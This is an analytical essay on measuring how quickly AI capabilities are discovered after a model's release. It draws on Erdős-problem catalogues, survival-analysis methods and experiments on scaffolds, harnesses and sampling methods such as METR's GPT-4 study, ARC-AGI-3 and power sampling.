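Anyone who compiles a catalogue has to decide what counts as one finding. Tao's wiki gives a row to each contribution of an AI tool to a problem and sorts the rows by kind. Its editors no longer update it, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, includes the wiki's counts from a copy made in September 2026.

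| Category | Problems | Rows | Human involvement and earlier literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | Involvement not significant; no comparable literature found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | Involvement not significant; comparable literature found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | Involvement not significant; comparable literature known beforehand |
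| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Involvement significant; literature varies |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | AI helped to search for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 | A proof or result rewritten so that a computer can check it |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | AI helped with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

A problem can appear in several categories, so adding up the columns does not give the number of findings. Tao also notes, in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". He observed in a social media post that the solutions AI systems reached entirely on their own tended to be short and to follow a standard technique, while the harder results came from people who used AI for some of the steps.

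Even problems of similar difficulty may not be separate findings. In January 2026, AI systems solved problem 728, which asks when certain products of factorials divide one another, and solved problems 729 and 401 within days. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) then extracted one general theorem from the argument for 728 and showed that it settles all three. Under the wiki's rule, these are three findings, but a count of new arguments would give one. OpenAI's October 2026 collection of mathematics can also be counted in two ways. *From Solvers to Research* counts 719 manuscripts in it, grouped into 372 families of related results, and notes that neither number gives a success rate, because OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and then selected and combined the outputs.

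A catalogue of findings from released models needs an inclusion rule that leaves out results from models outsiders could not use. This rule excludes the best-known AI result on an Erdős problem, the counterexample to his unit distance conjecture that OpenAI announced in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI's model was internal and had no release date, so the result has no time to discovery.

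### Claims that the literature undid

Findings are hard to verify because a correct proof may not be new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 to Bloom's site. He and Liam Price had obtained it from GPT-5.2, and they believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had solved the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto then asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully for problems marked as open.

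A similar mistake had already embarrassed OpenAI in October. According to The Decoder, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had in fact found existing published papers that solved them.

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, later found the same one. People then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

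Of the 81 problems in the wiki's "standalone" and "alongside literature" categories, editors found comparable earlier work for 24, or about 30 per cent, assuming that no problem is in both. The true share may be higher, because a later search can find earlier work on a problem listed as standalone, but nothing can rule out an earlier proof. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that mathematicians found all the remaining AI solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed too minor.

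A result that was already published can still be evidence of what the model can do. If GPT-5 finds a forgotten paper, that is evidence of its ability to search and read. If it produces a correct proof without looking one up, it may have worked out the proof or remembered it from the training data, and the output alone seldom shows which. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, ran into this problem when they asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code. After several wrong arguments, it gave an elegant proof of a lower bound. They later learned that the same proof had appeared in a paper by Noga Alon nearly three years before. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that a fresh request to GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper.

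Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that it had not copied a published solution, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed one during training. If someone later finds a precedent, a compiler should therefore keep the row, change its category, and record both the date of the AI result and the date someone found the precedent.

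A computer check of a proof doesn't settle these questions either. Aristotle writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, but the computer checks the statement as someone typed it in, which may not be the question Erdős meant. Problem 728 shows how this can change the date of a finding. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a Lean proof based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The wording on Bloom's site was vague, and forum members decided that the proof covered only one reading and was a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the reading they had settled on, and Aristotle produced the full proof on 6 January. Sothanaphan adds that some members briefly thought the second proof used a human's mathematical idea, which would have moved it to another category. Barreto explained that it did not. A search for earlier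 literature found none.

### The lags in the rows

Subtracting a model's release date from the date of each finding in the catalogue gives the time to discovery. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2, including its Pro version, on 11 December 2025.

| Finding | Model | Date documented | Days since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published solutions to many "open" problems | GPT-5 | about 13 October 2025 | 67 |
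| Problem 333 (withdrawn) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 25 December 2025 | 14 |
| Problem 728, partial result | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 January 2026 | 24 |
| Problem 728, full result | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 January 2026 | 26 |
| Problem 729 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 10 January 2026 | 30 |
| Problem 401 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 January 2026 | 31 |

The fall from 67 days to 26 may not mean that people now discover capabilities more than twice as fast. Searching for old papers and proving new theorems are different abilities, and the October date has more to do with people than with GPT-5.

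Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the October finds to an idle evening when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, began browsing Bloom's site. The paper on GPT-5 experiments reports that GPT-5 Pro found the solution to Problem 339 on the first attempt, given only a screenshot of the problem's web page. The problem comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, so checking by hand which citing papers might solve it would have taken a very long time. This success prompted a wider search, in which GPT-5 was given a link to or a screenshot of each problem and told to look for a solution online even though the site listed the problem as open.

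Everything needed for this search existed in August. Bloom's site was more than two years old, GPT-5 was on sale, and some of the solutions had been in print for decades. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief side comment in a 1961 paper that relies mainly on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. The solution to problem 515 is in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The first request about problem 339 succeeded, so most of the 67 days probably passed because nobody had asked. OpenAI could have changed the hosted model or its search tool in the meantime without telling anyone, but such a change isn't needed to explain the events.

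The time a capability takes to be found depends on how much attention it gets as well as on how capable the model is. Suppose people attempt a task *a* times a month and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The average wait for the first success is then about 1/(*a* × *p*) months. Ten attempts a month with a 5 per cent chance each give an average wait of two months, and so do two attempts a month with a 25 per cent chance. Nobody can tell from the wait alone whether the model was weak or people rarely tried. If *a* is zero, the wait continues however capable the model is.

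Attention also tends to spread from one success to the next. Bloom added comments to his site in August 2025, and a community formed there during the autumn. Feng and colleagues report that attention to the site rose sharply after OpenAI's October announcement, and the people behind several of the new finds knew of each other's work. By December, Barreto and Price were giving GPT-5.2 batches of problems. They had found that it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Since the people, the problems and the method were all ready when GPT-5.2 Pro came out, its short lags are weak evidence of how long an unexpected ability would stay hidden.

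The site's totals are consistent with this account. From January 2024 through August 2025, Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or about 5.6 a month. Feng and colleagues counted 483 solved problems in early 2026, and Quanta Magazine counted 565 in August, an increase of roughly 13 a month. These totals include human solutions, rediscovered old papers and newly added problems, so they measure activity on the site and not the strength of any model.

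### Dates in other lists

Other catalogues seldom give the dates needed to compute a lag. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems that papers claim to have resolved with AI, 14 of them explicitly Erdős problems. To qualify, a paper must make substantive use of AI and fully resolve a problem whose year of proposal is available. The list therefore gives the age of each problem. Talagrand's convolution conjecture, for example, dates from 1989 and has a proof from a system called Odin Automatic AI Research Agent. The problem was open for 37 years, but the lag after release cannot be computed from the agent's name, which does not identify a checkpoint with a release date. The paper treats the list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count.

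Lists of emergent abilities, which larger models show and smaller ones lack, usually record the model size at which each ability appears. Surveys of prompting techniques usually cite the paper that introduced each technique. Both supply publication dates, which give the latest date by which a method must have been invented. They don't show when anyone first found that the method worked on a particular released checkpoint. The citation date can also be late. The best-known paper on chain of thought came out 18 months after GPT-3's users had described the technique. A researcher could use such lists to find candidate cases but would have to date each one by hand.

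### One system on the whole database

A list of successes also leaves out the number of problems people tried, which is the denominator for a success rate. Tao (2026) pointed out in January that a person or company whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to report it, and that the few negative reports spread less widely on social media. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for recording failures as well as successes on the Erdős problems, and put the true success rate at "a percentage point or two". Records of failed searches help in a similar way, and after the October finds, Bloom, Tao and others began to post on the site when GPT-5 and other models had looked for an existing solution and found none.

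From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran one AI agent on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open, which gave them a denominator for a success rate. The agent, Aletheia, was built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. An automatic checker for arguments written in ordinary language picked out the answers that might be correct, and mathematicians then graded those.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 700 |
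|---|---|---|
| Possibly correct, according to the automatic checker | 212 | 30.3% |
| Graded clearly right or wrong by mathematicians | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Of these 13, already solved in the literature | 9 | 1.3% |
| Of these 13, apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong, although the automatic checker had accepted them. Another 50 were technically valid but addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. These unintended readings arose partly because some statements on Bloom's site contained copying errors, and in at least one case Erdős's own wording was flawed. Aletheia also lacked the site's definitions, so it often took a technical term in a different sense.

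The team's experts judged that none of the four apparently new results would justify a research paper by itself. Two answer only one part of a problem with several parts, and a third follows immediately from published work. The team at one point counted nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as experts inside and outside the team found earlier sources. *From Solvers to Research* still gives five new solutions and eight from the literature for the same project, whereas the version of 5 February 2026 gives four and nine.

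Nine of the 700 problems turned out to have been solved already, and others may have been too. The 13 successes include both results that Aletheia proved and other people's proofs that it found, so 13 out of 700 is not a rate of proof. Mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that the automatic checker rejected, and some of those may have been correct. Feng and colleagues also list six problems, including 728, 729 and 401, that other people solved with AI after the December run, none of which are among Aletheia's results. Aletheia's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what AI systems could do that winter, though a much better one than a list of successes could provide.

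Google DeepMind later ran another agent on 353 open problems that people had already written out in formal logic. The company reported in May 2026 that the agent had solved nine, or 2.5 per cent. This cannot show improvement over the 1.9 per cent in December, because formalised problems may be easier or clearer than the rest.

Announcement dates can also be misleading for the December run. Before Feng and colleagues published their paper in January, other people had independently obtained five of the team's 13 results, including those for problems 333 and 397. The team had internal logs to prove it was earlier, but a catalogue based on public announcements would credit the others. Feng and colleagues chose to give them priority.

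### Why recent models seem to give up their abilities faster

A catalogue of successes also leaves out every capability that people have not found by the day it closes, which statisticians call right truncation. This would happen even if everyone reported every finding promptly.

Suppose that two models are equally good and that people find exactly one new capability in each of them every month for a year after its release. One model came out 12 months before the catalogue closed, so its lags are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 months, with an average of 6.5. The other came out 3 months before the catalogue closed, so its lags are 1, 2 and 3 months, with an average of 2. People seem to find capabilities about three times as fast in the newer model, even though the rate is the same, because the catalogue closed before they made the later findings.

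The wiki has this problem on a smaller scale. Its data stop on 30 June 2026, so the longest lag after release it can contain is 327 days for GPT-5 and 201 days for GPT-5.2 Pro. Users also move to newer models, so there may never be later findings about GPT-5.

One remedy is to give all the models the same observation window. In the example above, a researcher would count only what people found in the first three months after each release, and get three findings for each model. This makes the comparison fair but throws away most of the older model's history. It also misses capabilities that take longer than the window to find.

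A better remedy is to fix a list of tasks in advance and record what happens to each. Unsolved tasks then stay in the data as censored cases, whereas a catalogue of successes would omit them. Censored tasks are useful because they count among the tasks that people could still have solved at each point.

### A worked example with unsolved tasks

The standard way to use censored cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for the survival of patients. It estimates S(t), the share of tasks that remain unsolved after time t. For every month i in which someone solves a task, let d(i) be the number solved in that month and n(i) the number still under observation just before. Then

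S(t) = the product of (1 − d(i)/n(i)) over all solution months i up to t.

Suppose organisers track which of ten tasks people can solve with one model. People solve one task in month 1, one in month 2 and one in month 5. The organisers withdraw two tasks in month 3 and stop observing in month 5.

| Month | What happens | Tasks under observation before | Factor | Estimated unsolved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
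| 1 | One task solved | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | One task solved | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Two tasks withdrawn | 8 | none | 0.80 |
| 5 | One task solved | 6 | 5/6 | 0.67 |

The withdrawal does not change the estimate in month 3, because nobody solved a task that month. It has an effect in month 5, when one solution among six tasks changes the estimate more than one among eight would have.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of tasks still unsolved at month 5 is 0.67. It counts the two withdrawn tasks as unsolved for the first two months and leaves them out after that. Counting seven of the ten tasks as unsolved gives 0.70, but this treats the withdrawn tasks as if people had kept trying and failing until month 5. Leaving the withdrawn tasks out altogether gives five unsolved tasks out of eight, or 0.63, but this discards the information that they stayed unsolved for the first two months.

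With only ten tasks, the estimate is very uncertain. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate its standard error, gives about 0.16, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.70 is much smaller than the uncertainty. The method still matters, because the bias in the naive figure does not shrink as the list gets longer. If organisers withdraw a fifth of a list of 1,000 tasks, the naive figure will be just as biased but will look far more precise.

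The method also assumes that the withdrawn tasks were as likely to be solved as those that remained, which is often untrue. If the organisers removed the two tasks because mistakes in the statements made them too easy, as happened with some Erdős problems, the model would probably have solved them soon. In the extreme case, it would have solved both by month 5, and the unsolved share would be 0.50. If it had solved neither by then, the share would be 0.70. A careful report gives this range as well as the estimate, and records why the organisers withdrew each task.

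A compiler has to treat solutions by people in the same way. If someone solves a task without AI, later attempts by the model may find the published answer, so the task is censored on the date of that solution and does not count as a success for the model. This matters for benchmarks such as *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), whose problems Bloom chose in advance for their apparent difficulty and interest. Epoch AI lists 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI, and the other 51 remain in the data as censored cases.

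## Testing the same model again with later methods

Every lag in a catalogue depends on who was trying what at the time. An experiment can remove that influence by scoring one checkpoint on a fixed list of tasks, first with the methods people had when the checkpoint was released and then with methods invented later. Several published experiments come close to this design. Most compare scaffolds for agents (models that act in a loop with tools), and a few compare ways of sampling answers from a model.

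### The ideal experiment

The weights have to stay the same throughout, which for a hosted model means requesting a dated snapshot. Let e₀ be the best method people knew when checkpoint m came out and e₁ a later one. The size of the finding is

G = s(m, e₁) − s(m, e₀).

If the checkpoint differs between the two terms, G also includes whatever the extra training added.

The person who developed the later method must not have worked on the test tasks. People usually improve a prompt or a scaffold by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best, and part of that score is luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever of 20 prompts it gets. Each prompt's score will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the best of the 20 will average about 59. A developer who reports the best score will be claiming a gain of about nine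 points that does not exist, since the same prompt would average about 50 on 100 new questions.

Each method also needs a date, because comparing two scaffolds that exist at the same time can show how large the elicitation gap is at that moment, but not how long it took to open. Budgets should also be equal, or at least reported. A method that writes ten answers and picks the most common one uses ten times the tokens, so a fair comparison gives the older method ten times as many tokens too.

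Finally, the test needs enough tasks and runs to distinguish a gain from chance. Suppose that on 200 tasks the later method solves 46 that the earlier one missed, and misses 30 that the earlier one solved. The gain is 16 tasks, or 8 percentage points. Its standard error is √(46 + 30 − 16²/200)/200, about 4.3 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 16.5 points. Four times as many tasks would halve the width of the interval. Running each task several times also helps, because some of the 76 changed results were probably due to chance in a single run.

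### METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help, used a design close to this one in March 2024. It wanted to estimate roughly how much later improvement a developer's safety buffer has to cover.

METR staff assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, excluding tasks METR had used to develop its agents. The tasks included building a simple web server, repairing a broken one, copying a small online game, making rough numerical estimates and answering questions from GAIA. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off. METR intended the budget to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

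METR started with a basic scaffold with a short prompt and two tools for running commands and Python code. In this scaffold, the GPT-4 base model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, had a success rate of 5 per cent (±2). The version OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30 per cent (±6). METR gives the gain as 26 points, about as much as its best agent gained by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

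METR then kept the June 2023 checkpoint and improved the scaffold. It added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images, and finally a reward model to rate possible actions. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and took the highest-rated one. The success rate rose to 38 per cent (±6), a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant.

Only these 8 points measure better use of a released model. The base model and the June 2023 version are different checkpoints, so the 26 points measure how much OpenAI's own training added. The 8 points also involved some new training, because METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the acting model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The acting model's own weights stayed fixed. The reward model roughly doubled the tokens used per step, but the extra tokens probably explain little of the gain, since success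 rates had already levelled off.

Web access may also have affected the result. GAIA and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, together made up 40 per cent of the weight, and METR took its GAIA questions from the part of the benchmark whose answers are public. METR reports no such case, but an agent with a good browsing tool might find an answer online instead of working it out, and its higher score would then look like greater ability.

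METR listed reasons why its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. This may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, without full access to the weights, and it did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the acting model on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks may also differ more from what OpenAI had trained the model to do, which would leave more room for improvement.

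A scaffold can also easily lower a score. In the same experiment, two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once a developer has trained the model competently for that kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

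### How much a better scaffold adds

By 2026 AI companies were selling their own scaffolds, which allowed a new test of METR's tentative conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for software work, each optimised for its company's own models. In February 2026 METR compared them with ReAct and Triframe, the two general scaffolds it uses for most of its measurements. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, an adviser plans each step, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies compare them, and the agent carries out only the highest-rated one.

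METR compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it added Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex. It then recalculated the horizons on many bootstrap resamples of the data. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

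A finding of no difference between scaffolds is convincing only if each was tested fairly. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. Some doubts remain, because METR thought that small changes to its Claude Code set-up, such as prompts against giving up early, might help moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do better in it. People also normally use these products interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help even though there was no user to reply.

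In Starace's June 2026 experiment on GAIA questions, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points, which gives the opposite impression. The three scaffolds were ReAct, one that writes a plan and then carries it out, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and scheduled three attempts at each question. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

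| Model | Level 1 (easier), without defective runs | Level 2 (harder), without defective runs | Level 2, defective runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. This held for the Claude models at Level 1, but at Level 2 Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest difference between scaffolds. The planner-actor-rater design beat ReAct at Level 2 by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, excluding defective runs. For Gemini and GPT-5.5 the advantage was 6 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

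Several features of the study make it hard to attribute these differences to undiscovered ability. The table compares the best of three noisy scores with the worst, so it would show positive differences even if the scaffolds were equally good. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so only the comparison between those two isolates the effect of scaffold structure. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, so the results may not apply to the way people normally run these models on hard tasks. The answers to the questions are public, and Starace did not run a planned check on GAIA's held-out questions. Answers memorised in training would raise a model's scores in every scaffold, so they are a poor explanation for the differences. Answers found on the web are a more serious possibility, because ReAct had a full browser and the other scaffolds had a search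 tool.

The largest recent effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same date: 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

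The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before acting. ARC Prize's full results, in per cent, can be compared at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
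| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored close to the maximum even without extra reasoning, so the benchmark cannot measure how much further the harness might have raised its ability. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098, so a larger budget does not explain the difference in scores. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

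Earlier, in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and ran this test itself on public games, so ARC Prize's test of Astra on its semi-private set is stronger evidence.

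OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The low scores came from a test that left out methods customers already had. ARC Prize left them out because giving every company the same minimal harness allows a like-for-like comparison, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Standard score is useful for ranking companies' models under equal conditions, but measuring what Astra can do requires the Provider Adapter score.

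Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to mistakes. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent, from another harness, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both, changing the model raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

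These experiments started from different baselines, so they disagree less than they seem to. METR replaced one competent scaffold with another and gained almost nothing. On ARC-AGI-3, the baseline ran a model without the memory it was trained to use, in games that require remembering what earlier moves revealed. Starace compared a default agent with two structured ones while reasoning was off. The evidence fits a pattern in which a bad scaffold can hide a lot of ability, while improvements to a good one usually add little.

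The pattern is only somewhat reassuring, since testers may not learn that their scaffold was bad until someone builds a better one. METR's tasks are also mostly software and research work, which developers have strong commercial reasons to train for. There may be more room for improvement on long tasks whose success is hard to check, because developers cannot train for those as easily. Starace also cites a result on software tasks from Pimpale and colleagues, in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33 to 62.2 per cent. But Anthropic released two checkpoints under that name in 2024, so a difference between published scores for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" may come partly from a change of weights.

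### New ways of sampling from an unchanged model

Sampling methods allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can run them on unaltered open weights. A base model has had its main training but no further training to follow instructions or reason. Developers often improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked how much of that improvement they could get from the base model just by changing how they sampled its outputs.

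A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, draws whole answers in proportion to that probability raised to a power α, which makes likely answers even more likely. A low temperature setting, the more familiar way to favour likely outputs, instead raises the probability of each next token to a power.

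Power sampling and low-temperature sampling can favour different answers. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. One begins with the word A and has a probability of 44 per cent, and the other two begin with B and have 28 per cent each. With α = 2, power sampling squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the answer beginning with A rises to 55 per cent. Low-temperature sampling squares and rescales the probabilities of the first word, which are 44 per cent for A and 56 per cent for B. A then falls to 38 per cent, even though the most likely answer begins with it.

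Computing the exact probabilities would mean adding up over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a draft, x. The algorithm picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything from there, which gives a new version, x′. It accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]},

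where p is the model's own probability for a text and q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The algorithm repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens. With the settings and answer lengths in the experiment, the whole process generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du used α = 4 and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA. The scores are in per cent.

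| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling gained 25.2 points on MATH500 and came close to reinforcement learning without changing the weights. But low temperature alone gave 19.4 of those points, and anyone could have used that setting from the day Alibaba released the model. Only the other 5.8 points came from the method invented in 2025. So e₀ in the ideal experiment has to be the best earlier method, not the default.

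The researchers tuned α on MATH500, one of the benchmarks they used to test the method. This probably introduced little bias, because accuracy stayed fairly stable for any α of 2 or more. The unequal budgets matter more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Talwar and colleagues showing that taking the best of several ordinary samples recovers most of the method's gains.

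Later researchers improved the method on the same frozen model, which gives a short series of dated results. In February 2026, *Power-SMC* (2026) replaced the repeated rewriting with several candidate answers that the model writes in parallel, each weighted by how well it fits the power distribution. It matched or beat the 2025 sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In June, *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrated the rewriting on places where the model was unsure of the next token. It reported 75.8 per cent on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with speed-ups of up to 12.6 times over the 2025 method. The rise from 74.8 per cent amounts to five of the 500 questions, which is well within chance. After the first improvement, later methods mainly made it faster to reach the same ability.

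In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the 2025 sampler on three other base models and found gains of only 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH-500. Much of the apparent decline from 25 points comes from a stronger baseline, because their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's gains over low-temperature sampling were 3.0 to 7.8 points across their three models. In the new test, models trained with reinforcement learning still scored about 8 to 12 points higher than base models using the sampler.

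On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the sampler brought no consistent gain, and for the larger Qwen model it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling. The share of responses with no final answer within the 8,192-token limit also rose, from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the sampler let a model solve new problems or only solve the same ones more often. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base eight tries at each of the 500 MATH problems. Ordinary sampling solved 408 at least once. Power sampling solved 400, including only two that ordinary sampling had missed. The higher single-try score therefore reflects greater reliability, not a wider range of abilities. Anyone measuring a finding has to state whether they mean reliability or range, because a method can raise one without raising the other.

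In the same experiments, the researchers found a much simpler method, which was to force the base model to begin its answers with "Alright", as the version trained with reinforcement learning typically did. This raised the base model's single-try score on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 13.23 per cent, which is 35 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The base model already had the ability, but the researchers learned which word to use by looking at the trained model.

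In their next experiment, the trained model chose the next token only where its top choice differed from the base model's, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain, but it cannot count as elicitation from the base model because it used the trained weights at every step.

### Whether a finding carries over to later models

A measured gain applies only to the checkpoint it was measured on, and later models often gain much less from the same method. Step-by-step prompting is the best-studied example, and even on the models of its time it did not help on every task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* analysed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, answering directly was almost as accurate as step-by-step prompting unless the question or the model's response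 contained an equals sign.

Newer models benefited less from step-by-step instructions and worked examples, even on reasoning problems. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) compared models from December 2023 with models from August 2024. The older models usually answered a plain question with just "True" or "False", and the instructions and examples made them more accurate. Two proprietary models from August 2024, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gained very little. They already wrote much longer answers to the plain question, which suggests that their developers had trained them to reason in steps or added a hidden instruction to do so.

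The developers had made step-by-step prompting part of the baseline, so G for step-by-step prompting, as defined above, was close to zero on the new checkpoints. The method's effect on the old checkpoints had not changed.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tried the opposite instruction, prompting models trained for long reasoning to skip it. When the models made several attempts within a comparable number of tokens, they did better without long reasoning for most numbers of attempts. More reasoning has had mixed results. *Think Twice* (2025) had reasoning models go over a problem again, and over four rounds QwQ-32B rose from 80.3 to 83.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy first rises and then falls as prompts such as "Wait" extend the reasoning. Using the same token budget for several independent answers and taking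 a majority vote gave up to 20 per cent higher accuracy than one extended answer. Comparisons need equal budgets because a gain from another round of reasoning may come only from the extra tokens, which might have achieved more if used another way.

### When the test changes and the model does not

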